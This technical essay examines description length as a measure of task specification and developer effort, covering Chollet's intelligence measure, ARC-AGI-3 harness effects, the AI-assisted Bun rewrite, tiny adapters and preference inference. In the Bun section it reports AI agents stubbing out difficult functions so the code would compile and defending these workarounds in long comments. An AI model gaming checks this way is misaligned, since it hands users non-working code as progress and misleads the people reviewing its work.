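Another example from Goldblum and colleagues is less convincing. A near state-of-the-art image model fits in 280 characters of code for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They conclude that, with only tens of thousands of examples, a developer could choose among all models that short and still expect good results on new data. At 8 bits per character, the code takes 2,240 bits. With 20,000 examples, the same bound then allows a gap of 20 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 310,000 examples. Encoding the characters more efficiently would help, but the allowed gap would still be much wider than for a choice from a fixed list.

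These counts are a poor measure of labour. The 26.6 bits identify a model on a list that somebody has already written. Training every model on that list for one hour would take more than 11,000 years of computing, and Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical. The 280 characters of code depend on PyTorch, which is far longer, and on years of research into which designs work. A model's description is also the same length whether its developer found it on the first try or the fiftieth.

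### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Design choices can also carry knowledge about a task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task by building in priors, meaning knowledge the system has before it starts learning, or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store an enormous number of situations from a video game with a good move for each, then copy the move from the most similar one. With enough data it would play well, but it would be useless at any other game.

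Chollet therefore separates two meanings of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation requires that the developers haven't met them either. If an engineer studies a set of photographs and writes fixed rules for classifying them, only photographs the engineer has not seen can test the rules fairly. In the 1960s, the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, but its developer had worked out the abstract form of the solution and programmed it in.

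To measure these quantities, Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill when the task is tested, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Let A<sub>0</sub> be the learner before training. The generalisation difficulty is the share of S that R does not already supply:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{K(S \mid R)}{K(S)}$$

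The developer-aware version also gives away whatever the developers built into the learner:

$$\text{GD}_{\text{dev}} = \frac{K(S \mid R, A_0)}{K(S)}$$

Priors are the share of S that the untrained learner already contains:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)}{K(S)}$$

Experience adds up what the learner could still find out about S from the data d<sub>t</sub> at each step of training, given its state A<sub>t</sub> at that point:

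$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \big[K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t)\big]$$

Irrelevant data and repetition of information the learner has already absorbed add nothing to E. If a slow learner needs to see the same information many times before absorbing it, every repetition it needs adds to E.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns priors and experience into skill:

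$$\text{Intelligence} = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_C p_C\,\frac{\text{GD}_{\text{dev}}}{P + E}\right]$$

The average is over tasks T, θ<sub>T</sub> is the required skill, and ω<sub>T</sub> is the value somebody places on reaching it. The sum is over the courses of training C that bring the learner to that skill, each weighted by its probability p<sub>C</sub>, so a learner that succeeds only half the time gets less credit.

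The formula divides by what the developers supplied, though people sometimes describe it as subtracting this. Subtraction appears only in the definitions of P and E. If a learner ends up with all the information in S and never needs the same information twice, P and E add up to about one, however the total is split between them. In that case, more built-in knowledge lowers the score only through GD<sub>dev</sub>.

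We can try this on addition modulo 113, with 8 bits per character as a rough stand-in for K. If all the training pairs have sums below 113, the shortest program that fits them is `a+b`. Turning it into `(a+b)%113` takes six more characters, or 48 bits. The full program is 72 bits, so GD is 48/72, or two thirds. If a developer builds in the rule that every result is reduced modulo 113, the learner can pass the test, but GD<sub>dev</sub> falls to nearly zero and P rises to two thirds. The learner gets almost no credit because the developer supplied the modulo rule, which the examples didn't contain.

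Nanda and colleagues used roughly 3,830 random pairs. Many of the sums exceed 112, so the shortest program that fits the pairs is almost certainly `(a+b)%113` itself. GD is then zero, which means that by this definition their network did not discover the rule, although it took about 10,000 passes through the data. The measure treats R as already available, so it ignores the work of finding it.

Chollet accepts that tasks of this kind have no generalisation difficulty. He argues that the simplest rule for past data often discards information that would help in the future. In his example, a point at −0.75 has the label "false" and one at 0.15 has the label "true". The short rule "x is greater than 0" fits both, but it fails on a new point at −0.1 that is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the new point correctly. The example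 shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not how often it fails on real data. A different new point could just as easily have favoured the short rule.

P doesn't measure labour either, since it is the same whether a developer copied a rule from a textbook or spent ten years discovering it. No one can calculate these quantities exactly, because they all depend on K. Chollet says it would generally be impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses small puzzles on coloured grids that require knowledge only of basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

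### One model, two harnesses

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't remove the developers' influence on the score. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A language model plays the games through a harness, the software that shows it the game state, passes on its moves and determines what information it keeps between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's September 2026 results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations instead of dropping their beginnings. The table gives the score and total cost, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, for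 four of the six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Even with reasoning set to "none", the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than the best Standard harness result, at a lower cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement between models was large, but much of the reported difference came from the change of harness.

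OpenAI had found the same effect with Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

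Two on-off settings take two bits to specify, but the software behind them is much longer, and the developers had to study records of failed games to find out that the settings mattered. The settings would hardly change Chollet's P, which measures built-in knowledge about the task, because they contain no information about any particular game. P therefore misses this part of the developers' contribution, which helps the model keep what it has learned.

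ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the tools its developers designed for it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The number of moves roughly measures experience within a game, but it doesn't include what Astra had learned in training.

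In another setup, Astra could write and run its own code. It built small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a planner for moving guards. Human developers would normally have written such tools, so the same code can count as developer effort in one system and as the model's own work in another.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

A program's length can be a very poor guide to the labour needed to produce it. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, his widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. COCOMO's basic formula estimates that developing a program of that size takes about 1,760 person-months, or nearly 150 years for one person, but the translation took 11 days with one engineer directing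 the agents.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude summarised the discussion in a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust code must often state explicitly. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated the remaining files in parallel, and two more checked each translation for mistakes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. None of the code worked at first, and the agents spent much of the remaining time fixing compiler errors and failed tests.

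Most of the gap between 1,760 person-months and 11 days is unrelated to AI. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well could have done the port by hand in about a year, or 36 person-months, which is about a fiftieth of the COCOMO figure. COCOMO estimates the labour of developing a program, but the design of this one already existed. The Rust version contains little information that isn't in the Zig version and the translation guide, so its conditional complexity given those two is far below its complexity on its own.

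If Sumner's estimate is right, the agents account for the rest of the reduction, from 36 person-months to less than half of one. Their work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about $4,600 for each of the 36 person-months. The 11 days exclude later work, including 11 rounds of security review. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account isn't independent. Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a Bun version number newer than any official release at the time. This supports Sumner's statement that the tool already uses the Rust version, but doesn't test his labour figures.

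The new program isn't shorter than the old one. By July it had about 780,000 lines of Rust, though this count may include comments and later additions. Measuring labour by length would therefore give the port a higher figure than the original, even though the port took far less labour.

Some of the labour went into short instructions. At one point the agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and justified these workarounds in long comments. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. He had to read the agents' output to discover that they needed this one-sentence rule.

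The port also relied on earlier work by Bun's developers. Their tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the agents could run them unchanged on the new version. On Linux, the tests made about 1.4 million checks, and Sumner merged the code only when all the tests passed on every platform. A team designing a new toolkit of the same size would also have had to decide what the toolkit should do and write the tests.

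## Specifying a task to a model that has already been trained

Sumner's agents could already use Zig and Rust, so the old code, a guide and a few rules were enough to specify the task. Conditional complexity can measure such instructions. K(task | model) is the length of the shortest program that does the task when it can read and run the model's weights without counting them toward its length. The program can ignore the model, so K(task | model) exceeds K(task) by at most a constant. Access to a model barely shortens the program for addition modulo 113, which takes only nine characters of code without one. It makes the program for translation into French far shorter, because a program without the model would have to contain much of the information about both languages that is stored in the weights.

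Nobody can compute K(task | model), but any message that gets the model to do the task gives an upper bound on it.

| Task specification | Example | Bits | What the receiver has for free, besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,000 characters | at most 8,000 | the software that runs the model |
| Labelled examples | 100 labels from ten classes | about 332 | the inputs and the training procedure |
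| Rewards | 90,000 marks of right or wrong | at most 90,000 | the problems, the training procedure and the random seed |
| Adapter | 13 numbers of 16 bits | 208 | the rule that turns the numbers into changes to the weights |

An adapter is a small set of numbers that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. The last two rows use figures from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on 7,500 school mathematics problems in three passes, with four attempts at each problem per pass. A sender could also transmit the reward function, which here is a short program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. If an average answer takes 10 bits, the key takes 75,000 bits.

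All these bounds can be far too high. If a prompt were as predictable as Wikipedia was to Llama 2, a code based on the model's own predictions would need only about 710 bits for 1,000 characters. Many other wordings would also have worked, and the bits that specify which one was used carry no information about the task.

A short prompt can take a lot of work to write. Recording which of 20 drafts is best takes about 4.3 bits, but comparing the drafts on 200 questions means checking 4,000 answers. At a minute each, that takes about 67 hours if a person has to check them. The author also has to know what a good answer looks like, and may learn this only by reading bad ones.

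### Excess description length

Labels take fewer bits when the model can already predict some of them. A prequential code takes advantage of this, but its length also includes whatever stays unpredictable after training. In January 2026, Donoway, Joren and colleagues proposed subtracting that part in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. For n labelled examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

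$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)} - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where p<sub>i−1</sub> is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples, and L<sub>test</sub> is the final model's average loss on new examples, in bits.

Suppose the prequential code for 1,000 labels takes 1,500 bits, and the final model needs 0.1 bits for each training label but 0.8 for each new one. The prequential regret is 1,400 bits and the EDL is 700. The other 700 bits of regret come from details of the training set that don't help predict new labels.

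Donoway and colleagues prove that the average EDL is never negative if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Under the same condition, they show that training lowers the expected loss on new data by EDL/n plus a nonnegative amount. This makes EDL/n a lower bound on the improvement, although they describe it as an upper bound. A third theorem compares EDL with surplus description length, an older measure that subtracts the lowest loss any setting of the weights could reach. Per example, the two measures converge as the data grow, provided that training eventually finds the best setting. EDL is easier to use because that lowest loss is usually unknown.

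In one of the paper's simple cases, the labels are random and the model keeps giving them equal probabilities, so the EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues claim that it stays near zero however long training lasts. This is doubtful, because a network that memorises random labels from ten classes often becomes confidently wrong about new ones. If it ends up needing 8 bits for each new label instead of 3.32, the EDL for 1,000 examples is about −4,700 bits. The first theorem doesn't rule out a negative EDL here, because memorising breaks its condition.

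One example can reveal a lot if its answer is surprising or is a whole paragraph. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the right answer is "yes", the label takes 10 bits to encode and leaves a single rule. If it is "no", the label takes about 0.001 bits and eliminates only that one rule. The average is 0.011 bits. A yes-or-no label never averages more than one bit, because the average information from a label can't exceed the label's entropy. Donoway and colleagues write that it can, but this is incorrect.

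### Teaching or eliciting

Developers often want to know whether fine-tuning taught a model something new or elicited a capability it already had. This matters for safety because somebody with little data might be able to elicit a dangerous capability that the model doesn't normally show.

Donoway and colleagues model teaching as collecting concepts. A task has K equally common concepts, and one example of a concept is enough to save Δ bits on every later example of it. After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

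$$K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \tfrac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100 concepts and a saving of 5 bits, the EDL is about 0.4 bits per example at 20 examples, rises to 1.5 at 179, and falls back to 0.5 at 1,000. It starts low because each new concept helps with only a small share of the test, and it falls later because most examples repeat concepts the model has already learned. When the model already has the capability, Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall from the start, and the total EDL to be small compared with the improvement.

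They report that experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models match these patterns. First teaching a model multiplication in a different notation turned a teaching task into an eliciting one, and reduced the information the task needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can be enough to bring out much of its maximum performance.

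The shape of the curve can be misleading, however. Someone who started measuring the 100-concept task at 200 examples would see only the falling part and might conclude that the model already had the capability. The EDL per example can also fall early on because the model is learning the format of the answers, even if it still has to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits in the answer.

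### Adapting a model with very few numbers

Adapters give another estimate of how much information it takes to specify a task to a trained model. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta trained a short list of numbers, which a fixed random rule converted into changes to all the weights. The language model RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers to reach 90% of the fully fine-tuned score at judging whether two sentences mean the same, and 774 at judging whether two questions do. At 32 bits each, that is about 6,600 and 24,800 bits. Guessing already earns part of the score, so reaching 90% of it takes less than 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

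*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took training thousands or tens of thousands of weights.

Morris and colleagues went down to a single number with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a layer's grid of weights by adding

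$$A\,\big(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u\big)\,B$$

A contains the columns of the two strongest patterns in the layer's existing weights, and B contains their rows. Each P<sub>i</sub> is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix that mixes these patterns. Training adjusts only the multipliers v<sub>i</sub>, which many layers can share. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. GSM8K contains school problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

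| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

By these averages, 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training. But the first and last rows come from a different research group, so some of the differences may be due to how each group ran the tests. In Morris and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K alone, the same model started at 76% and reached 91% with 13 numbers. The gain on GSM8K was therefore 15 points in one set-up and less than 4 in the other.

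The training method also mattered. When the model learned from written solutions instead of rewards, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Rewards depend only on whether the answer is right, but Morris and colleagues suggest that a model copying solutions has to store details of their wording, most of which don't affect correctness.

Other models respond much less. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested a variant in which all layers share the same multipliers. With up to four numbers, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 changed by at most 1.9 points for Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Much larger adapters raised Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on GSM8K, so those two models could improve, but apparently not in the few random directions the small adapters allowed. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points with up to four numbers.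 That test didn't exactly repeat Morris and colleagues' experiment, because it used fewer numbers and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens.

Some of the gains may come from making the model's output less random. Kulkarni and colleagues trained four numbers on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 64.9% to 73.3% when it drew each token at random from its predictions, but fell by about a point from 88.0% when it always chose the most probable token. A version of the model specialised in mathematics gained 9 points with that second method, so less randomness can't explain every result.

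The smallest adapter that works also depends on the search method. Reinforcement learning that adjusted two numbers raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model by 4.6 points. Kulkarni and colleagues' method, which tries several hundred settings and uses the results to choose the next ones, raised it by 24.7 points.

Where such adapters work, they are strong evidence of eliciting. A 208-bit message is too short to contain methods for solving mathematics problems, and the random grids contain no mathematics. AlphaZero's short training program could produce new knowledge through an enormous amount of computing, whereas an adapter takes effect at once. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly changed its style, for example by writing longer answers. They also cite evidence that the original training data of Qwen models may have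 included similar problems.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do. In its experiments, adapters with 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the model matched the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning. This is much weaker evidence, because 0.3% of seven billion parameters is still 21 million.

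### Can simplicity replace the specification?

Instead of writing prompts, labels and rewards, people can let a system infer what they want by watching them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Because people make mistakes, the system has to infer both their goals and how they fall short of them. *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argues that the simplest explanation of people's behaviour need not be the right one.

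To make the observer's task easier, they assume it already knows the person's policy π, which says what the person does in every situation. A reward function R scores each possible action, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Here are four explanations of a chess player who often loses.

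| Planner | Reward function | What the player wants |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get a high score, with human errors | R: high for winning | to win |
| Ignores the reward and produces π | zero for everything | nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest score | 1 for each move the player makes, 0 for all others | to make exactly these moves |
| The first planner with the sign of its input reversed | −R: high for losing | to lose |

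All four predict the same moves, but a helper who believed the last one would help the player lose.

To see whether simplicity can separate them, start with any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour. A short program can run p on R to get π, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a constant. Another short program can turn π into the second or third pair in the table. Combining the two steps gives

$$K(\text{second or third pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

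These degenerate pairs are therefore at most a constant c more complex than the simplest explanation. The fourth pair differs from the first only by two changes of sign. Like K itself, c depends on the programming language, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it is small in any reasonable one, since picking the highest score takes only a short loop.

They also expect the intended pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes, and π doesn't contain that information.

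One reply is that Occam's razor may be sufficient, because the inequality doesn't show that the intended pair is longer than a degenerate one. The shortest description of everything a person does might well begin with their goals and habits of thought and calculate the behaviour from those. A degenerate pair would then need the same content plus some extra code. If the extra code took 30 bits, the Solomonoff prior would give the intended pair about a billion times as much weight. Physics seems to support this reply. A program that outputs the whole history of the universe is also at most a constant longer than the laws and starting conditions together, and physicists still find the laws.

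But physicists can accept either description, since both make the same predictions. With preferences, the split determines what a helper should do, and observing more behaviour can't settle which split is right. The reply is also weakest against the reversed pair. Changing two signs turns the intended pair into the reversed one, or back again, so their lengths can differ by only a few bits. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about goals or planning that it can't infer from behaviour. Some of these could be very short, such as "People usually do better than chance at getting what they want", which would count against the reversed pair.

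### Have language models made human values cheap to specify?

Language models learn from text in which people often say what they regret, admire or consider unfair, so they may already contain many of the assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI progress, has argued that human values are now much easier to specify than people concerned about AI risk once expected. A developer no longer has to write them out as code, but can ask a model in a short prompt whether an outcome would be good, and the answers are usually sensible.

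Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reply that the hard part is making a system pursue what somebody has specified. They think this is unsolved even for a bounded task that depends little on human values in general, such as making one particular object and then stopping.

Barnett and MIRI are partly talking about different description lengths. Barnett's argument is about the number of bits needed to get good judgements from a model. A prompt that works gives an upper bound on that number, at least for the kinds of cases people have checked. MIRI's argument is about the number of bits needed to get a system that acts on those judgements, including in situations unlike its training. A prompt that produces the right verdict but not the right action gives no upper bound on this second number.

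Barnett's point still matters for the second problem, because developers can use a model's judgements as a reward function. Whether this works depends on what the trained system ends up pursuing. Many different goals could earn the same rewards during training, much as many reward functions fit the chess player's moves. The adapter experiments measure scores on mathematics tests, so they don't show what a model pursues elsewhere. Even if some 208-bit adapter would make a model do a bounded task and then stop, developers would still have to recognise it among 2<sup>208</sup> candidates.

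## General learners against task-specific constraints: which total is shorter

A short prompt or adapter fully specifies a task only for a receiver who already has the model. Any other receiver also needs the model, and a large model takes far more bits than most programs written for a single task. The large model can still give the shorter total if people use it for enough tasks.

Suppose that a general model takes G bits, each task takes another g bits to specify, and a specialised system for one task takes s bits. For n tasks, the general model and its specifications take G + ng bits, while the specialised systems take ns. The general model has the shorter total when

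$$n > \frac{G}{s-g}$$

With a gigabyte of weights, a kilobyte per prompt and a megabyte per specialised program, the right-hand side is just over 1,001, so the general model and its prompts are shorter in total than the specialised programs from the 1,002nd task onward.

The formula only works if s is larger than g. At 8 bits per character, the expression `(a+b)%113` takes 72 bits, but the instruction "Add a and b modulo 113" takes 176. Each task like this one adds more to the general model's total than to the task-specific total.

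The answer also depends on how the sender transmits the general model. The next table keeps the same prompts and specialised programs.

| What the sender transmits | Length | Tasks needed for the general model to win |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as stored | 1 GB | 1,002 |
| Requential code, one bit per weight | 62.5 MB | 63 |
| Training code only | 10 KB | 1 |
| Training code and a trillion tokens of compressed text | about 344 GB | about 344,000 |

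The requential figure assumes 16 bits per stored weight. The last row uses the estimates by Finzi and colleagues, which put a trillion tokens of text at about 2,750 billion bits.

If we count only its training code, the general learner has the shorter total on the first task, at 11 kilobytes against a megabyte. This count leaves out the training data and computation. A company that downloads a trained model doesn't have to supply either, so the prompt is nearly all it has to provide. For the developer who trained the model, the data and computation may account for most of the effort.

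The third row is also unfair to the specialised systems. If a megabyte of specialised software consists mostly of trained weights, another 10 KB of code might reproduce it from data that isn't counted in the total. The specialised system would then be a kilobyte shorter for one task, but the general learner would be shorter for two or more.

Specialised programs can share code too. If half of each one-megabyte program is the same in all of them, the sender transmits that half once, and the general model gives a shorter total only from 2,004 tasks instead of 1,002. The more code the programs share, the more the collection resembles a general system with short task specifications.

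All of this assumes that both kinds of system do the tasks equally well. If they don't, a two-part code has to include corrections. In the example, a prompt saves 999 KB per task, or about 8 million bits. If the general model needs 0.1 more bits of correction per answer than the specialised program, the corrections cancel that saving after about 80 million answers.

### No free lunch

The calculation takes for granted that one learner can handle all n tasks. People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that it can't. David Wolpert published a well-known version in 1996, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple form of it. Take every possible way of assigning C labels to a fixed set of inputs, and give all these assignments equal probability. Then every learning algorithm, whatever its training data, has an average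 error on the remaining inputs of

$$1 - \frac{1}{C}$$

Averaged over all tables with 113 possible answers that agree with the training pairs, any learner's error rate on the unseen answers is 112/113, or 99.1%. Each unseen answer takes each of the 113 values equally often among these tables, so the training pairs contain no information about the rest of the table.

The theorem is a poor argument for specialised learners, because it applies to them as well. A built-in constraint helps only if some tables are more likely than others, which contradicts the theorem's assumption. In another version of the theorem, every learner does badly on some task that a different learner does perfectly, but this matters only if somebody needs that task done.

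Lattimore and Hutter object to the assumption of equal probabilities. Under that assumption, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one, even if people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years. Lattimore and Hutter use the Solomonoff prior instead and prove that some algorithm then does better than chance.

Their proof uses two labels, 0 and 1, and a training set that contains all but k of the inputs. If every training label is 1, the algorithm predicts 1 for the rest. The function that always gives 1 has a very short program, so its prior weight stays above a fixed minimum however many inputs there are. Only 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 other functions agree with it on the training set, and the weight of each shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The algorithm therefore gains on the constant function and loses almost nothing on the others.

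They call this result "extremely weak", and it is, since the whole advantage may come from one trivial function. They then construct an algorithm that does well on all structured problems if its training data are good, but it is computable only in the limit, which means that it keeps revising its answers and nobody can tell when it has finished.

### A version with Kolmogorov complexity

Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem that shows what is wrong with uniformly random tasks. Draw n labels at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss, in bits per label, of at least

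$$\log_2 C - \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2(1/\delta) + c}{n}$$

If a classifier had a lower loss, its program and a list of corrections would compress the labels, and random labels almost never compress. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, an 8,000-bit classifier has a loss of at least 3.16 bits per label with 99% probability, ignoring c, compared with 3.32 for guessing. Wolpert's theorem is about unseen examples, whereas this one shows that a short classifier can't fit random labels even on the examples it has seen.

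Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2 to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB in its original order and 837 MB after shuffling. For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the compressed sizes were 8.36 GB in the original order and 9.69 GB after shuffling. Shuffling doesn't change how often each value occurs, so the difference in size comes from patterns in the order.

Compressible data aren't necessarily learnable, though, as the output of pseudorandom generators shows. A general learner needs tasks whose regularities it can find in a reasonable time, and we can learn only by experiment how many real tasks are like that.

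### Image networks on spreadsheets

In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of many unrelated datasets, given the inputs. The compressed message contains the network's compressed weights, corrections to its predictions, and the code that rebuilds the network and decodes the message. To keep the description of the weights short, they restricted training to a few hundred to a few thousand random directions. They also balanced the classes in the tabular datasets by discarding examples, so that a network couldn't save bits just by favouring the most common class.

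On most of these datasets, the whole message was much shorter than the labels encoded with equal probabilities. The code takes up about 2.5 KB of the message, or 20,000 bits, which must exclude the software libraries it runs on. For a task with two classes, the message can't save any bits unless the dataset has more than 20,000 examples. A sender with many datasets would transmit the code only once, and its length would be G in the break-even formula.

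They also gave spreadsheet data to a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Such a network applies the same small filters across the whole image. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither assumption holds for a table of airline delays in which each column has been turned into one pixel in an arbitrary position.

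The network still predicted well on new examples, and the finite-hypothesis bound came close to its measured test error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple solutions almost entirely explains the result. The bound shows that short descriptions were enough for these tasks, but it doesn't show that the image network was a good choice. A network designed for tables might have had a lower error, and they don't report that comparison. They also trained the network separately on each dataset, so they tested one design on many tasks rather than one model that can do them all.

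### Simple sequences before and after training

Language models allow a more direct test of simplicity bias. Goldblum and colleagues listed arithmetic expressions built from the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and whole-number division, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest expression that produces it, and looked up the probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigns to the sequence.

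The probability of a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, which resembles the Solomonoff prior. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smaller versions did. But GPT-3 was trained on a lot of text containing simple number sequences, so it may have learned the preference from that data.

To separate the two, they had GPT-2 models with random weights generate binary sequences. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated. The untrained models produced repetitive ten-symbol sequences far more often than coin tosses would. The table gives the average complexity of 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source.

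| Source | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Coin tosses | 98.36 | |

Goldblum and colleagues report extremely small p-values for all six models, but with so many samples even a tiny difference gives a small p-value. Random weights shortened the average pattern by less than 0.4 symbols, and training shortened it by 37 to 52. So about 1% of the trained models' preference for repetition was there before training. The measure also detects only exact repetition, so it would miss any preference for other kinds of simple sequence.

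### Soft biases and hard constraints

A hard constraint rules out every function that violates it, while a soft bias only gives those functions longer codewords. Goldblum and colleagues recommend a learner that can represent almost any function but has a soft bias towards simple ones.

A short calculation supports soft constraints, which allow exceptions but add little to the description length. Given any code for the functions that satisfy a constraint and any code for all functions, we can combine the two by putting a 0 in front of each codeword from the constrained code and a 1 in front of each codeword from the general one. If the constraint is right, the combined code needs one more bit than the constrained code to describe the right function. If the constraint is wrong, the combined code can still describe the right function, but the constrained code can't.

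Goldblum and colleagues fitted curves with high-degree polynomials and penalised the higher powers of x more heavily. The same learner did at least about as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and as a high-degree one when data were plentiful. They then tried the idea on photographs, taking a weighted average of the outputs of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, and a larger image transformer, either ViT or Swin. They penalised the weight given to the transformer.

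| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet and ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet and Swin | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The CIFAR datasets are small, whereas ImageNet has more than a million training images. The combinations nearly match the better network on every dataset except CIFAR-100, where adding ViT to GoogLeNet reduces accuracy by about 3 percentage points. So a developer would not have to choose a network by hand for each size of dataset, but would have to train, store and run both networks, and the description of the combined learner includes both sets of weights.

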